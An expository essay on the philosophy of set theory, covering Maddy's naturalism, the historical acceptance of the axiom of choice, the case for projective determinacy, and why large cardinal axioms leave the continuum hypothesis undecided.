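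According to Arealism, there is no good reason to think that sets exist or that the axioms are true. Heron's *Set-theoretic justification and the theoretical virtues* (2020) quotes Maddy's explanation that "well-developed methods of confirming existence and truth aren't even in play" in pure mathematics. On this view, fruitfulness is only a reason to use an axiom. An Arealist still does set theory in the same way and would reject V = L on the same grounds.

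Maddy thinks that little depends on the choice between them. As Tiles explains in a review of the book, the dispute is over whether pure mathematics is a science like physics and biology. If it is, words such as "true" and "evidence" apply to it in the usual way. Maddy doubts that this question has a definite answer. She holds that the two ways of speaking are "equally well supported by precisely the same objective reality", which consists of facts about mathematical depth. For example, the axiom of choice plays a basic role in many fields, and large cardinals form a scale for measuring the strength of theories, regardless of what anyone decides.

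This argument is persuasive about the work of set theorists, who would adopt the same axioms whether they were Thin Realists or Arealists. The difference between the two positions matters more to someone deciding what credence to have in CH. A Thin Realist can treat that credence as an estimate of how likely the best set theory is to imply CH, but for an Arealist there may be no fact that could make the credence right or wrong.

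Tiles doubts that Thin Realism is entitled to claim that CH has a definite truth value. "CH or not CH" is a theorem of classical logic, but it doesn't show that CH has a definite truth value unless the axioms describe a single universe. The axioms have many different models, so the idea of a single universe must come from somewhere else. Tiles also objects that a community's own sense of objectivity cannot be the only guide to whether its results are reliable in other fields, since alchemists and astrologers also had that sense. Jeffrey Roland makes a related criticism in *Maddy and mathematics* (2007). Naturalism about science is attractive because it can explain why scientific methods are reliable, but Maddy's version seems unable to do the same for mathematics without breaking its own rules.

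### Weighing the virtues

Maddy describes the facts about depth as "entirely objective", and holds that the whole mathematical community could be wrong about them. Heron separates two claims here. The weaker claim is that an axiom objectively has or lacks a particular virtue, such as simplicity or the power to unify different fields, and Heron accepts this for the sake of argument. The stronger claim is that there is also an objective fact about which axioms are best overall. This requires a way of weighing the virtues against one another, and Heron argues that mathematics does not provide one.

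The argument comes from Thomas Kuhn, who observed that scientists share a list of virtues for theories but no formula for combining them. Giving every virtue equal weight would not avoid the problem, because that is also a choice. Scientists can at least adjust their weights when a theory's predictions succeed or fail, but Heron sees no similar way to correct the weights in set theory. In the case of V = L, someone who cares most about simplicity and definite answers could prefer it, while someone who cares most about generality would reject it, even though they could agree about everything that follows from V = L and from its alternative.

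Heron concludes that two people who reason perfectly and know all the logical facts could still disagree about CH, and counts this as a sense in which CH might be absolutely undecidable. It does not follow that CH has no truth value, since a Robust Realist could say that one of the two is mistaken. But the argument is a serious problem for Thin Realism, which relies on the best mathematics to determine whether CH is true.

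### Explanation as the common standard

Barton and colleagues share Heron's doubts about depth. They cite experiments by Matthew Inglis and Andrew Aberdein, who asked mathematicians to evaluate the same proof. Some rated its usefulness highly and others poorly, and they disagreed just as much about its beauty, intricacy and precision. Neither career stage nor research area predicted the ratings. These results suggest that mathematicians do not perceive depth uniformly, although the experiments tested judgments about a proof rather than an axiom.

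Barton and colleagues also point out that almost every proposed axiom is fruitful in some way. The axiom of determinacy, which states that one player has a winning strategy in every infinite game of the kind Gale and Stewart studied, implies that every set of real numbers has a well-defined length. But it contradicts the axiom of choice, which is also fruitful.

Barton and colleagues propose that intrinsic and extrinsic justification are not separate kinds. One of their examples is Gödel's rejection of V = L. In 1947 he suggested only that an axiom opposite to V = L might refute CH. By 1964 he judged that V = L did not fit the concept of set, and he was also citing Scott's theorem about measurable cardinals. Barton and colleagues suspect that the theorem influenced his view of the concept, but they say the evidence is inconclusive.

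On their account, both kinds of argument are attempts to explain mathematical data, which include the axioms and theorems a community already accepts. A good explanation must be consistent and must not contradict well-established data. It gains further support if it has verifiable consequences in Gödel's sense.

Heron replies that nobody has said what it means for an axiom to explain a theorem. Accounts of explanation in science often appeal to what would have happened if things had been different, but mathematical facts could not have been different. Work on explanation in mathematics is mostly about why some proofs are more illuminating than others. Heron therefore recommends dropping explanation and relying directly on the virtues, which brings back the problem of how to weigh them.

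Barton and colleagues' account fits how set theorists argue, since they move back and forth between the concept of set and the consequences of axioms. But its definite criteria cannot rule out V = L, which is consistent if ZF is and contradicts no theorem of ZFC. Successful predictions cannot rule it out either, because they mainly support an axiom's consistency, and large cardinal axioms can be consistent even if every set is constructible.

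## How did the axiom of choice come to be accepted?

Mathematicians have already settled one long dispute over an axiom that their other axioms neither prove nor refute. When Ernst Zermelo stated the axiom of choice in 1904, it caused an international controversy. Hilbert wrote in 1926 that no axiom had been attacked more, and Abraham Fraenkel thought that only Euclid's axiom of parallels had been discussed more, as Moore (1982) reports in *Prologue*, the opening of a history of the axiom. By the middle of the century, most mathematicians used the axiom of choice freely.

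The axiom of choice is the claim that for any collection of non-empty, non-overlapping sets, some set has exactly one member in common with each. Russell illustrated it with infinitely many pairs of shoes and of socks. The set of all left shoes contains one shoe from each pair, so the axiom isn't needed for shoes. The two socks in a pair are alike, so no rule picks one from every pair. If there were finitely many pairs, we could choose the socks one at a time in a proof, but a proof is finite and can't include infinitely many choices. With the axiom, we can still conclude that a set with one sock from each pair exists. This seems obvious because every pair has a sock to pick and no choice interferes with another, but it also seems strange because the axiom gives no way to tell which socks are in the set.

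### Zermelo's theorem and the five letters

In 1883 Cantor called it a "law of thought" that every set has a well-ordering, an order in which every nonempty subset has a first member. The usual order of the real numbers is not a well-ordering, because the positive real numbers have no first member. Other mathematicians did not find Cantor's law obvious, and by 1895 he had decided it needed a proof.

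Zermelo's proof starts from a set M and uses the axiom to get a function that chooses one member from each non-empty subset of M. The idea is to put the chosen member of M first, then the chosen member of what remains, and so on, past infinitely many steps if necessary. To avoid an endless process, Zermelo considered all the well-ordered subsets of M in which each member is the one the function chooses from what remains of M once the earlier members are removed. Given any two of these subsets, one is a beginning of the other, so they combine into a single longest one. This longest subset is all of M, because otherwise one could add the chosen member of the part left out at the end and get a longer one.

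The proof doesn't describe the resulting order, and Émile Borel objected in print that arguments with uncountably many arbitrary choices lie outside mathematics. Borel, René Baire, Henri Lebesgue and Hadamard then exchanged letters, which were published in 1905 as "Five letters on set theory". Lebesgue thought that one cannot prove an object exists without defining it. Baire denied that being given an infinite set means being given all its subsets. Only Hadamard sided with Zermelo, replying that whether a correspondence exists is a separate question from whether anyone can describe it.

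### "Necessary for science"

Zermelo answered the critics in 1908. One of them, Giuseppe Peano, had objected that the axiom did not follow from the principles in Peano's own system. Zermelo asked how Peano had arrived at those principles. His answer, which Maddy quotes, was that Peano must have examined the inferences mathematicians had come to accept, and noted that the principles behind them were intuitively evident and "necessary for science". Zermelo claimed that both reasons applied equally well to the axiom of choice.

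As evidence that the axiom was self-evident, Zermelo pointed out that Cantor, Dedekind and others had used it for years without stating it. He conceded that self-evidence is partly subjective, but thought his other reason for accepting the axiom, that mathematics needed it, could be tested objectively. He listed seven theorems that he thought nobody could prove without the axiom. The first, now called the Partition Principle, is that a set divided into non-overlapping, non-empty parts has no more parts than members.

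Another of the seven is that a union of countably many countable sets is countable. The usual proof lists the members of each set, arranges the lists as the rows of a table, and goes through the table diagonal by diagonal. But a countable set can be listed in many ways, so the proof requires choosing one list for every row. In 1963 Feferman and Lévy showed that this choice is unavoidable by proving that if ZF is consistent, so is ZF together with the claim that the real numbers are a union of countably many countable sets.

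The critics needed such theorems too. Maddy notes that Baire, Borel and Lebesgue all used the axiom without realizing it. Lebesgue's theory of length, for example, uses it to show that the length of a union of countably many non-overlapping sets is the sum of their lengths. The proof covers each set with intervals whose total length is nearly as small as possible, which means choosing a cover for every set. The theory would fail if the real numbers were a union of countably many countable sets, because each countable set has length 0 and so the whole line would too.

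Zermelo published his axioms for set theory in the same year. According to Maddy, he wanted to secure the well-ordering theorem by listing everything its proof assumed, rather than to avoid the paradoxes, as people often suppose. He also made the general point about evidence, writing that "principles must be judged from the point of view of science".

### The algebra textbook

Algebraists found more and more uses for the axiom in the 1920s and 1930s. One was to show that every vector space has a basis, a set of vectors from which one can build every other vector in exactly one way. One constructs a basis by adding vectors that cannot be built from those already chosen, until none are left. In an infinite space this may take infinitely many arbitrary choices. Max Zorn's 1935 version of the axiom lets algebraists skip this process and conclude directly that some set of vectors, none of which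 can be built from the others, cannot be enlarged without losing that property.

Bartel van der Waerden's textbook *Modern Algebra* (1930) made many of these applications widely known. His Dutch colleagues then persuaded him to give up the axiom, and he removed it from the second edition in 1937. Maddy, drawing on Moore's history, recounts that other algebraists protested so strongly against the restricted version of algebra that he restored the axiom and all its consequences in the third edition, in 1950.

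The algebraists said that they could not do without the axiom, not that it was true. For vector spaces, they were right that they needed it. In 1984 Andreas Blass proved in ZF that the axiom of choice follows if every vector space has a basis, so nobody can accept that every vector space has a basis and reject the axiom.

### Sets without a length, and two balls from one

The axiom also has consequences that many people dislike. In 1905 Giuseppe Vitali used it to construct a set of real numbers that has no length. Take the numbers from 0 up to but not including 1, and put two of them in the same group if their difference is rational. By the axiom, there is a set V that contains exactly one number from each group. Now shift V by every rational number in the interval, moving anything that reaches or passes 1 back to the start. The shifted copies do not overlap, and together they fill the interval,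 so their lengths should add up to 1. But there are countably infinitely many copies, all of the same length as V, so the total would be 0 if that length were 0 and infinite if it were positive. V therefore cannot have a length.

Stefan Banach and Alfred Tarski proved in 1924 that one can divide a solid ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them, using only rotations and shifts, into two balls of the original size. The lecture notes *Axiom of Choice* describe a version with five pieces, two for one copy and three for the other.

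The main idea comes from combining rotations. Let a and b be rotations of a sphere about different axes, with angles such that no combination of a, b and their reverses a⁻¹ and b⁻¹ brings every point back to its place unless the steps cancel. Once such steps are cancelled, each combination is a unique "word" in these four letters. Putting an a in front of every word that begins with a⁻¹ cancels the a⁻¹ and leaves exactly the words that do not begin with a. Together with the words that begin with a, these make up all the words. The same works for b, so four non-overlapping groups of words yield two complete copies of the collection.

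To transfer this to the sphere, we sort its points into families, with two points in the same family if some word carries one to the other. The axiom of choice lets us choose one starting point in each family. Every other point then corresponds to the word that leads to it, apart from countably many exceptions that need separate treatment. The groups of words become pieces of the sphere, and putting *a* in front of a word becomes a rotation.

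Borel treated a similar result, published by Felix Hausdorff in 1914, as evidence against the axiom. But neither result is a contradiction, because rotating a piece preserves its volume only if it has one, and some of these pieces have none. The axiom conflicts only with the expectation that every set has a volume, and that expectation comes from experience with solid objects, which are nothing like these pieces. Most mathematicians gave up the expectation and continued to work with sets that have a length or volume, which include all the Borel sets.

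### What Gödel, Cohen and Solovay changed

After Russell's paradox, critics could reasonably fear that the axiom would turn out to be inconsistent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kurt Gödel*, Gödel removed this fear in 1935, two years before he proved the corresponding result for CH. Both proofs use the constructible universe L. Since a formula defines each constructible set from earlier ones, one can well-order them all by stage, then by formula, then by the earlier sets that the formula mentions. Taking the first member of each set gives the required choices, so the axiom of choice is true in L and cannot introduce a contradiction unless ZF already contains one.

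This made the axiom safe to use but did not show that it was true. V = L also holds in L, yet most set theorists reject it.

Fraenkel had taken a step toward showing that the other axioms do not prove the axiom of choice. In 1922 he considered a universe with countably many pairs of "atoms", objects that have no members but differ from one another, like Russell's socks. For each set he kept, swapping the two atoms in a pair leaves the set unchanged, for all but finitely many pairs. A set with exactly one atom from each pair would change under every swap, so it is not in this universe. The method does not work for ZF, which has no atoms because objects with the same members are equal. In 1963 Cohen used forcing to add sets with so little pattern that they could play the role of the atoms, and showed that ZF does not prove the axiom.

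Philip Jourdain spent years trying to prove the axiom of choice, and Cohen's theorem later explained why nobody could succeed. The theorem had little effect on mathematicians, since van der Waerden had restored the axiom to his algebra textbook thirteen years earlier.

Robert Solovay's model, published in 1970, shows more about what mathematicians would lose by rejecting the axiom of choice. Assuming that ZFC with an inaccessible cardinal is consistent, Solovay built a model of ZF in which every set of real numbers has a well-defined length. The model also satisfies dependent choice, a weaker axiom that allows a sequence of choices, each of which may depend on the one before. Dependent choice is enough for most of classical analysis, including Lebesgue's theory. Vitali's set and the Banach–Tarski pieces do not exist in the model, so constructing them requires more than dependent choice.

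This is close to the mathematics that the French critics wanted. Maddy mentions that they eventually separated the forms of choice they accepted from those they did not. But an argument that goes back to Wacław Sierpiński shows that Solovay's model has more of Vitali's groups than real numbers. One can therefore divide the line into more non-empty parts than it has points, which the first theorem on Zermelo's list rules out. Someone who rejects the axiom of choice because the Banach–Tarski theorem is unbelievable has to accept something at least as odd.

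### Gödel's notebooks

Gödel claimed later in life to have found an independence proof for the axiom of choice in the 1940s, but he never published one. In *Goedel Volumes 4 and 5*, Urquhart (2003) called the proof a mystery after reading Gödel's published correspondence, and doubted that Gödel would have referred to notes that did not exist.

In November 2026 the logician Jan von Plato described in *The Guardian* what Gödel's notebooks from the early 1940s contain. Kowal reports in *Claude odkrył matematyczne skarby ukryte przez lata* (2026) that von Plato had studied the 16 notebooks since 2017. They fill 1,009 pages, mostly in an obsolete shorthand, and a single page could take a week. In September 2026 he gave Claude his transcriptions and six books about Gödel. Two days later he had a 650-page analysis, which he checked page by page, according to InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект розшифрував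 1009 сторінок надскладних записів відомого математика* (2026).

Gödel's notebooks contain a nearly complete independence proof. It fails at one step because he used a wrong definition, although he had used the right one two years earlier. Claude reconstructed the argument, and the proof checker Coq verified it. Claude also listed 663 theorems, sketches and ideas from the notebooks. Von Plato said that about 400 of them passed Coq as stated, about 200 needed repairs and about 50 were false (EconoTimes, *Claude Identifies 663 Proof Candidates in Gödel’s Unpublished Notes*, 2026).

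The reconstructed proof is correct, so the remaining dispute is about credit. Joel David Hamkins, who had not seen the reconstruction, told *The Guardian* that it was unclear how much belonged to Gödel and how much to Claude. The proof may also be for a weaker theory than ZF. Urquhart describes the result claimed in 1942 as one for simple type theory, a weaker system in which every object has a fixed level. If this is the proof in the notebooks, it would establish less than Cohen's theorem even with the right definition.

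### Truth or convenience?

Zermelo's two reasons persuaded different people. Set theorists mostly came to agree with Hadamard that a set can exist whether or not anyone can define it. Donald Martin, for example, considers the axiom one of the least problematic in set theory once people stop confusing existence with definability. Algebraists accepted the axiom because they wanted the theorems that depend on it. Lebesgue seems to have been moved by neither reason. According to a story Jan Mycielski heard from Tarski, a French journal twice rejected a paper showing that the axiom is equivalent to a statement about the sizes of infinite sets. Maurice Fréchet wrote that an implication between two well-known truths was not new, and Lebesgue wrote that an implication between two falsehoods was of no interest.

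The unwitting uses are the best evidence that the axiom belongs to the ordinary concept of set, because the people who relied on it were not trying to defend it, and some of them opposed it. But frequent use is not proof, since Frege found Basic Law V natural enough to build a system on it, and it turned out to be inconsistent. The critics also mostly needed only countably many choices, so their practice supports countable or dependent choice much better than it supports a well-ordering of the real numbers.

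Algebraists applied the decisive pressure to accept the full axiom, but they would have protested just as strongly if it were false. They could not have discovered the error by calculation, because every arithmetical theorem of ZFC is already a theorem of ZF. Their protest is therefore evidence of truth only for someone who thinks, like Maddy's Thin Realist, that sets are whatever the most fruitful set theory describes. Anyone else has to rely on Hadamard's idea of an arbitrary set, which Baire and Lebesgue rejected. Students now learn that idea together with the axiom, so it adds little evidence that they find the axiom obvious. According to a review from the Mathematical Association of America, Moore's history ends with a remark by Dana Scott, who called the axiom "surely necessary" and wished that someone could find a way to make it self-evident too.

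## Why do many set theorists accept projective determinacy?

Supporters of projective determinacy (PD), an axiom about infinite games, have had to argue for adding it to ZFC because mathematicians were not already using it. By contrast, mathematicians were using the axiom of choice long before Cohen showed that ZF does not prove it. Koellner considers the case for PD the strongest current example of extrinsic justification, and reports that most specialists in the field accept PD.

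### Luzin's question

Mathematicians discovered the projective sets because of a mistake by Lebesgue. In 1905 he studied the functions one can build from polynomials by taking limits, hoping to keep analysis free of oddities like Vitali's set. In one proof he wrongly assumed that the projection of a Borel set in the plane, meaning its shadow on the horizontal axis, is also a Borel set. The lecture notes *We don’t know and we will never know* recount how Mikhail Suslin, a student in Moscow, noticed the error about ten years later. Lebesgue had thought that, for a shrinking sequence of sets, the common part of the shadows is the shadow of the common part. This fails for the set of points above height 1, the set of points above height 2, and so on. Each of these sets has the whole line as its shadow, but no point belongs to all of them, so the shadow of their common part is empty.

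Suslin and his teacher Nikolai Luzin called the projections of Borel sets analytic, and proved that they are all measurable, which means they have a well-defined length. The analytic sets and their complements form the first level of the projective sets. The second level consists of the projections of those complements, together with the complements of these new sets, and so on through every finite level. A projective set is therefore a set that can be defined by a formula about whole numbers and real numbers, where each projection corresponds to the phrase "there is a real number".

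The analysts could not show that the sets at the second level are measurable. In 1925 Luzin wrote of the measurability problem that "one does not know and one will never know" (quoted in Koellner). The analysts also wanted to know whether every uncountable projective set is as large as the set of all real numbers. If so, no projective set could be a counterexample to CH.

Luzin was right as far as ZFC is concerned. If V = L, some well-ordering of the real numbers is projective. Vitali's set, formed by taking the first number under this ordering from each of his groups, is then projective but not measurable. However, Solovay showed in 1965 that if we start from a universe with an inaccessible cardinal, we can use forcing to reach one in which every projective set is measurable.

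### The games

In the games of Gale and Stewart, player I wins if the players' alternating moves form a sequence in a fixed set A. Suppose A is countable, with members s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. Player II can win by choosing a first move that differs from the second term of s₀, a second move that differs from the fourth term of s₁, and so on. The final sequence then differs from every member of A.

Suppose two players take turns choosing natural numbers forever, and the first player wins if the resulting sequence is in a set A. Projective determinacy (PD) is the axiom that one player has a winning strategy whenever A is projective. ZFC proves this for Borel sets, but not for all analytic sets.

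The axiom of choice implies that the same claim does not hold for every set A. There are as many strategies as real numbers, and the axiom lets us well-order the strategies so that each has fewer predecessors than there are real numbers. We go through the strategies in this order and pick, for each one, a sequence that could result from following it, which we keep out of A if the strategy is for player I and put into A if it is for player II. Each strategy allows as many sequences as there are real numbers, because the opponent moves freely, so we can always pick one that we have not yet used. Every strategy then loses against some sequence of replies, so neither player has a winning strategy. But the construction depends on a well-ordering that the axiom of choice does not define, so it gives no reason to think that A is projective.

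Jan Mycielski and Hugo Steinhaus, who proposed determinacy for all sets in 1962, knew about this conflict and suggested that their axiom might hold in a smaller universe. Their intuitive argument for the axiom was that if both players are infinitely clever and know exactly what A is, the result cannot depend on chance. Maddy sets this argument aside because, if it supports anything, it supports determinacy for all sets, which contradicts the axiom of choice.

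### How one axiom answers the old questions

Morton Davis devised a game that shows how determinacy settles the question about sizes. Let A be a set of infinite sequences of 0s and 1s. At each turn, player I names a finite block of digits, possibly empty, and player II adds a single digit. Player I wins if the resulting sequence is in A. We can code the moves as whole numbers, and the coded game is projective if A is.

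Suppose player I has a winning strategy. Each series of choices by player II leads to a different sequence, and all of these sequences are in A. So A is as large as the set of real numbers.

Now suppose player II has a winning strategy, and let x be any member of A. Player I cannot make the game produce x, so there is some position p that agrees with x so far, but from which player II's strategy always answers further digits of x with a digit that differs from the next one in x. Each later digit of x is therefore the opposite of player II's reply to the digits before it, so p determines x completely. There are only countably many positions, so A is countable.

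In 1964 Mycielski and Stanisław Świerczkowski used another game to show that PD makes every projective set measurable. PD also settles a problem about selection. A projective set in the plane may contain many points on the same vertical line, and to uniformize it is to keep exactly one point on each vertical line that it meets. The axiom of choice says that this is always possible, but the analysts wanted the new set to belong to the same class as the old one. At each level, either the sets obtained by projection or their complements have this property:

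| Level | If V = L | If PD is true |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Complements | Complements |
| 2 | Projections | Projections |
| 3 | Projections | Complements |
| 4 | Projections | Projections |
| 5 | Projections | Complements |

ZFC proves the first two rows and leaves the others open. Maddy reports that before anyone knew what determinacy implied, most experts with an opinion, including Gödel, expected the alternation to continue. Yiannis Moschovakis had a mathematical reason to expect this. He could carry a closely related property from the complements at one level to the projections at the next, using a proof that takes the smallest of certain values. Taking the largest values should have carried it one step further, but that proof failed. Moschovakis considered the proof "false, but natural" and thought some extra assumption would repair it. About a month after the logician John Addison discussed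 both patterns in a 1967 talk, he, Moschovakis and Martin found that determinacy was such an assumption.

Deriving the alternating pattern was a success for projective determinacy, since nobody had designed the axiom to produce it. But ZFC does not settle the pattern at the third level, so there the axiom matched only what experts expected. Moschovakis also pointed out that the new proofs work at the first level, where they need only the simplest games and reprove theorems the analysts already had. The proofs from V = L do not apply at the first level, because they depend on the projective well-ordering.

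### From consequences to large cardinals

The early defenders of determinacy compared it to a hypothesis in physics and did not claim that it follows from the concept of set. Martin wrote in 1977 that it was "certainly not self-evident", and Moschovakis wrote in 1980 that no one claimed direct intuitions for or against it. Martin hoped someone would derive it from large cardinal axioms, which some set theorists found plausible for other reasons.

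In 1970 Martin proved that all analytic games are determined if a measurable cardinal exists, but a measurable cardinal is not enough to prove projective determinacy. Jack Silver studied a model that contains a measurable cardinal but also has a projective well-ordering of the real numbers, so some projective games in it are not determined.

In 1984 Woodin showed that if there is a supercompact cardinal, every projective set is measurable. Solovay and Reinhardt had introduced supercompact cardinals as a generalization of measurable ones, and before Woodin's result these cardinals had been useful mainly for consistency proofs. This history answers a possible complaint that set theorists tailored their axioms to the result they wanted.

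Woodin and Shelah then reduced the assumption to what are now called Woodin cardinals, which lie between measurable and supercompact cardinals in strength. Their definition uses truth-preserving maps from the universe of sets into a class M. Roughly, δ is a Woodin cardinal if, for every collection B of sets formed before stage δ, there is a smaller cardinal κ with the following property. For each stage below δ, there is such a map for which κ is the first ordinal moved, M contains every set formed before that stage, and B and its image under the map contain the same sets from before that stage.

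In 1985 Martin and Steel proved that if there are n Woodin cardinals with a measurable cardinal above them, all the games at level n + 1 are determined. Infinitely many Woodin cardinals therefore imply PD.

PD does not imply that these cardinals exist. If we cut the universe off at its first inaccessible cardinal, we keep all the real numbers, so PD stays true if it was true before, but no inaccessible cardinals remain. PD does imply that there are iterable models containing Woodin cardinals. Iterable roughly means that one can keep applying the maps a model's large cardinals provide without ever producing an infinite descending chain of members. *Projective Games on the Reals* (2019) states Woodin's theorem that PD is true if and only if, for every n and every real number x, there is a certain minimal iterable model built from x with n Woodin cardinals.

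Woodin never published his proof that such models imply determinacy, but Müller (2023), in *Determinacy Axioms and Large Cardinals*, describes how Itay Neeman later refined the result. For the other direction, *Mice with finitely many Woodin cardinals from optimal determinacy hypotheses* (2019) proves that if all the games at level n + 1 are determined, there is an iterable model with n Woodin cardinals. ("Mice" is the specialists' name for such models.)

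The equivalence is surprising because the game axiom does not involve large infinities. It also means that anyone who finds PD's consequences for projective sets convincing must accept that Woodin cardinals are consistent, and that anyone who believes in Woodin cardinals must accept those consequences.

### Rival axioms that imply PD

Set theorists have since derived determinacy from many axioms that seem unrelated to it. One is the proper forcing axiom, which is roughly that if a certain well-behaved kind of forcing could add an object meeting any ℵ₁ given requirements, then the universe already contains an object that meets them. Another is that we can call some subsets of ℵ₁ negligible and choose ℵ₁ of the others so that every non-negligible subset contains one of the chosen sets, apart from a negligible part. Steel proved that the first axiom implies determinacy and Woodin proved that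 the second does, even though the two contradict each other. Determinacy also follows from axioms proposed by Matthew Foreman that make CH true, whereas the proper forcing axiom makes it false.

The derivations use Woodin's core model induction, which starts from a strong axiom and shows step by step that there are inner models with more and more Woodin cardinals. In the published exchange with Feferman and colleagues, Steel wrote that for statements about the real numbers "we know of only one road upward", and claimed that every natural theory at least as strong as PD implies PD.

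When two axioms cannot both be true, the probability that one of them is true is the sum of their probabilities. The proper forcing axiom and the axiom about negligible sets are incompatible, and each implies PD, so someone with credence 0.2 in the first and 0.1 in the second should have credence of at least 0.3 in PD. This lower bound could be low for someone who doubts all the strong axioms. To get a higher figure from the convergence, one must think that some strong natural theory is probably true, whichever it is.

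The convergence holds only for natural theories, because a theory can be stronger than ZFC + PD and still refute PD. One example is ZFC + V = L plus the claim that there is a transitive model of ZFC with infinitely many Woodin cardinals. PD is true in such a model, so this theory proves that ZFC + PD is consistent and is therefore stronger than ZFC + PD, but it refutes PD. Steel does not count it as natural, because its strength comes from a claim about models of other theories.

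### Truths that forcing cannot change

Forcing can add new real numbers to a universe and so change which statements about all real numbers are true. For example, the statement "every projective set is measurable" is false in L, but if L contains an inaccessible cardinal, Solovay's method extends L to a universe where it is true. Shoenfield's theorem rules out such changes only for simple statements.

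Woodin proved that if Woodin cardinals exist, forcing cannot change the truth of many more statements. Let L(ℝ) be the collection of sets built by starting with all the real numbers and adding definable sets in stages, as in Gödel's construction of L. It includes every projective set. If there are Woodin cardinals above every ordinal, forcing cannot change the truth of any statement about L(ℝ), a property called generic absoluteness. The proof uses trees of finite approximations. One tree picks out the members of a set and another picks out the non-members. After forcing, every new real number still falls under exactly one of the two, so the old trees settle questions about the new numbers.

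This is part of what set theorists mean when they call the theory of projective sets under PD "effectively complete". They also mean that PD seems to settle every question about these sets that arises in ordinary mathematics. Koellner argues that PD is more successful at this than PA is in arithmetic. Several natural theorems about finite objects are true but independent of PA, and nobody knows of a similar example for PD and the real numbers.

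Gödel's theorem still applies, so if ZFC + PD is consistent, it does not prove its own consistency. Woodin's theorem rules out only independence proofs that use forcing, and it assumes Woodin cardinals above every ordinal, which is a stronger assumption than PD. V = L also settles nearly everything, so completeness is not a reason to think a theory is true. However, forcing makes V = L false as soon as it adds a set, whereas it leaves Woodin cardinals above every ordinal and does not change which sentences are true in L(ℝ).

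Woodin also proved a converse. If there are inaccessible cardinals above every ordinal and forcing cannot change the truths about L(ℝ), then every game in L(ℝ) is determined, and so PD is true. He also derived determinacy in L(ℝ) from three of its consequences, which are measurability, a similar regularity property and the uniformization of certain sets. So an axiom that contradicts PD cannot give L(ℝ) either the stability or the orderly theory. A skeptic can still ask why the universe should have these features.

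### The answers from V = L

V = L also gives a full theory of the projective sets, with answers opposite to those of projective determinacy. Steel replies that the subject rests on the idea that definable sets are free of the pathologies that come from a well-ordering of the real numbers. Under V = L, these pathologies appear at the second level of the projective hierarchy, and what remains is a theory about ℵ₁ that analysts would not find useful. This argument depends on what one wants from the theory. Steel also replies that someone who accepts large cardinals can keep everything proved from V = L as a description of L.

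A believer in V = L can keep all the arithmetical consequences of Woodin cardinals by adding that there are transitive models with such cardinals. No computation could then favor PD over this position. But the believer cannot also keep all the cardinals' consequences about real numbers. Martin, Steel and Woodin proved that PD is equivalent, level by level, to the truth of these consequences. A believer in V = L has to say that they hold only inside the models, which lack some real numbers. The models also cannot be iterable in the sense that Woodin's equivalence requires, since otherwise PD would be true.

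So the disagreement is over whether every real number is constructible. Someone who thinks of a real number as an arbitrary sequence of digits has no reason to expect each one to have a definition. This favors PD over V = L, although both could be false.

### Shared training and taste

Most of the people who find PD compelling belong to one research community. While preparing for the panel with Feferman and colleagues, Friedman observed that apparently no well-known mathematician outside set theory was even considering new axioms. He thought mathematicians in other fields saw set theorists as too concerned with generality and pathological cases.

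Training could affect which consequences look attractive and which theories count as natural. For example, Maddy notes that the alternating pattern looks less regular if one starts the levels with the Borel sets, which some people find more natural than starting with the open sets.

Koellner replies that the convergence comes from different assumptions, some of which contradict one another, whereas two number theorists who agree start from the same ones. Anyone can check the theorems connecting these assumptions, whatever their taste. Expectations also differed, since some experts in 1967 thought that measurable cardinals would produce the same pattern as V = L.

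Koellner adds that the only known proofs of the most striking connections go through inner models of large cardinals, and takes this as further evidence of hidden structure. But this shared method also means that the results are not independent. If there were one general reason why strong axioms yield iterable models with Woodin cardinals, it would explain all the derivations at once, and additional derivations would add little evidence. The convergence is unlikely to be a simple accident, but it is weaker evidence than the number of examples suggests.

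### Are the questions definite?

Feferman thought the notion of an arbitrary set was clear enough to support many axioms but inherently vague, so he denied that there is any fact about whether all projective sets are measurable. Predicativists hold a similar view. They accept the whole numbers, but they accept only those infinite sets that one can define without presupposing a completed totality of sets. For them, there is a right choice between PA + Con(PA) and PA + ¬Con(PA), but not between the two columns of the table above.

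Feferman also asked why the good properties of Borel and analytic sets should extend to all projective sets, when they do not extend to all sets. The derivation of projective determinacy from large cardinals answers this question, but only for people who already have some confidence in those cardinals. The appeal of projective determinacy's consequences does not answer it.

Steel objected that if the set of all real numbers is too vague, so is much of ordinary mathematics. Feferman replied that most of that mathematics needs only much weaker theories. He also conceded that few mathematicians would agree that the notion of an arbitrary real number is vague, since they can picture the points on a line. He expected more support for the claim that the notion of an arbitrary *set* of real numbers is vague. PD is about real numbers only, since a single real number can code a strategy or a complete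 play of a game, but CH is about arbitrary sets of real numbers. One can therefore accept that the notion of an arbitrary set of real numbers is vague, doubt that CH has a truth value, and still think that PD is true.

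## Why has the continuum hypothesis not been settled?

Gödel hoped that large cardinal axioms would decide the continuum hypothesis (CH), the claim that there are exactly ℵ₁ real numbers. These axioms imply projective determinacy, which answered the old questions about projective sets. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Continuum Hypothesis*, large cardinal axioms effectively settle every question of lower complexity than CH, but not CH itself, which was Gödel's test case.

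### Why large cardinals do not help

In 1967 Lévy and Solovay showed that a forcing can change whether CH is true and still be small enough to leave a measurable cardinal measurable. Cohen's forcing makes CH false by adding ℵ₂ new real numbers, using finite pieces of information about them. Another forcing makes CH true by using countable pieces of a list that pairs the real numbers with the members of ℵ₁. It adds the list without adding any real numbers. Both forcings use far fewer pieces than any measurable cardinal.

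A cardinal κ is measurable if one can suitably classify its subsets as large or small. Suppose the forcing adds a new subset A of κ. For each ordinal α below κ, we can record which pieces of information guarantee that α is in A and which guarantee that it is not. Since κ is inaccessible, there are fewer than κ possible records. Grouping the ordinals by record therefore divides κ into fewer than κ groups, one of which must be large. Because the ordinals in that group share a record, either all of them end up in A or none do. We can call A large in the first case and small in the second, and κ is still measurable.

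Similar arguments work for the other standard large cardinals. Adding one of these axioms to ZFC therefore leaves CH undecided, if the resulting theory is consistent. PD does not have this problem, because enough Woodin cardinals prevent forcing from changing the truths about real numbers. But CH is about arbitrary sets of real numbers.

### Cantor's partial results

Cantor tried to prove CH by starting with simple sets. A set of real numbers is perfect if it is non-empty, closed and free of isolated points, and every perfect set has as many points as the whole line. In 1884 Cantor and Ivar Bendixson showed that every uncountable closed set contains a perfect set, so no closed set has an intermediate size. Hausdorff extended the result to all Borel sets in 1916, and Suslin extended it to the analytic sets a year later. PD implies the same result for all projective sets.

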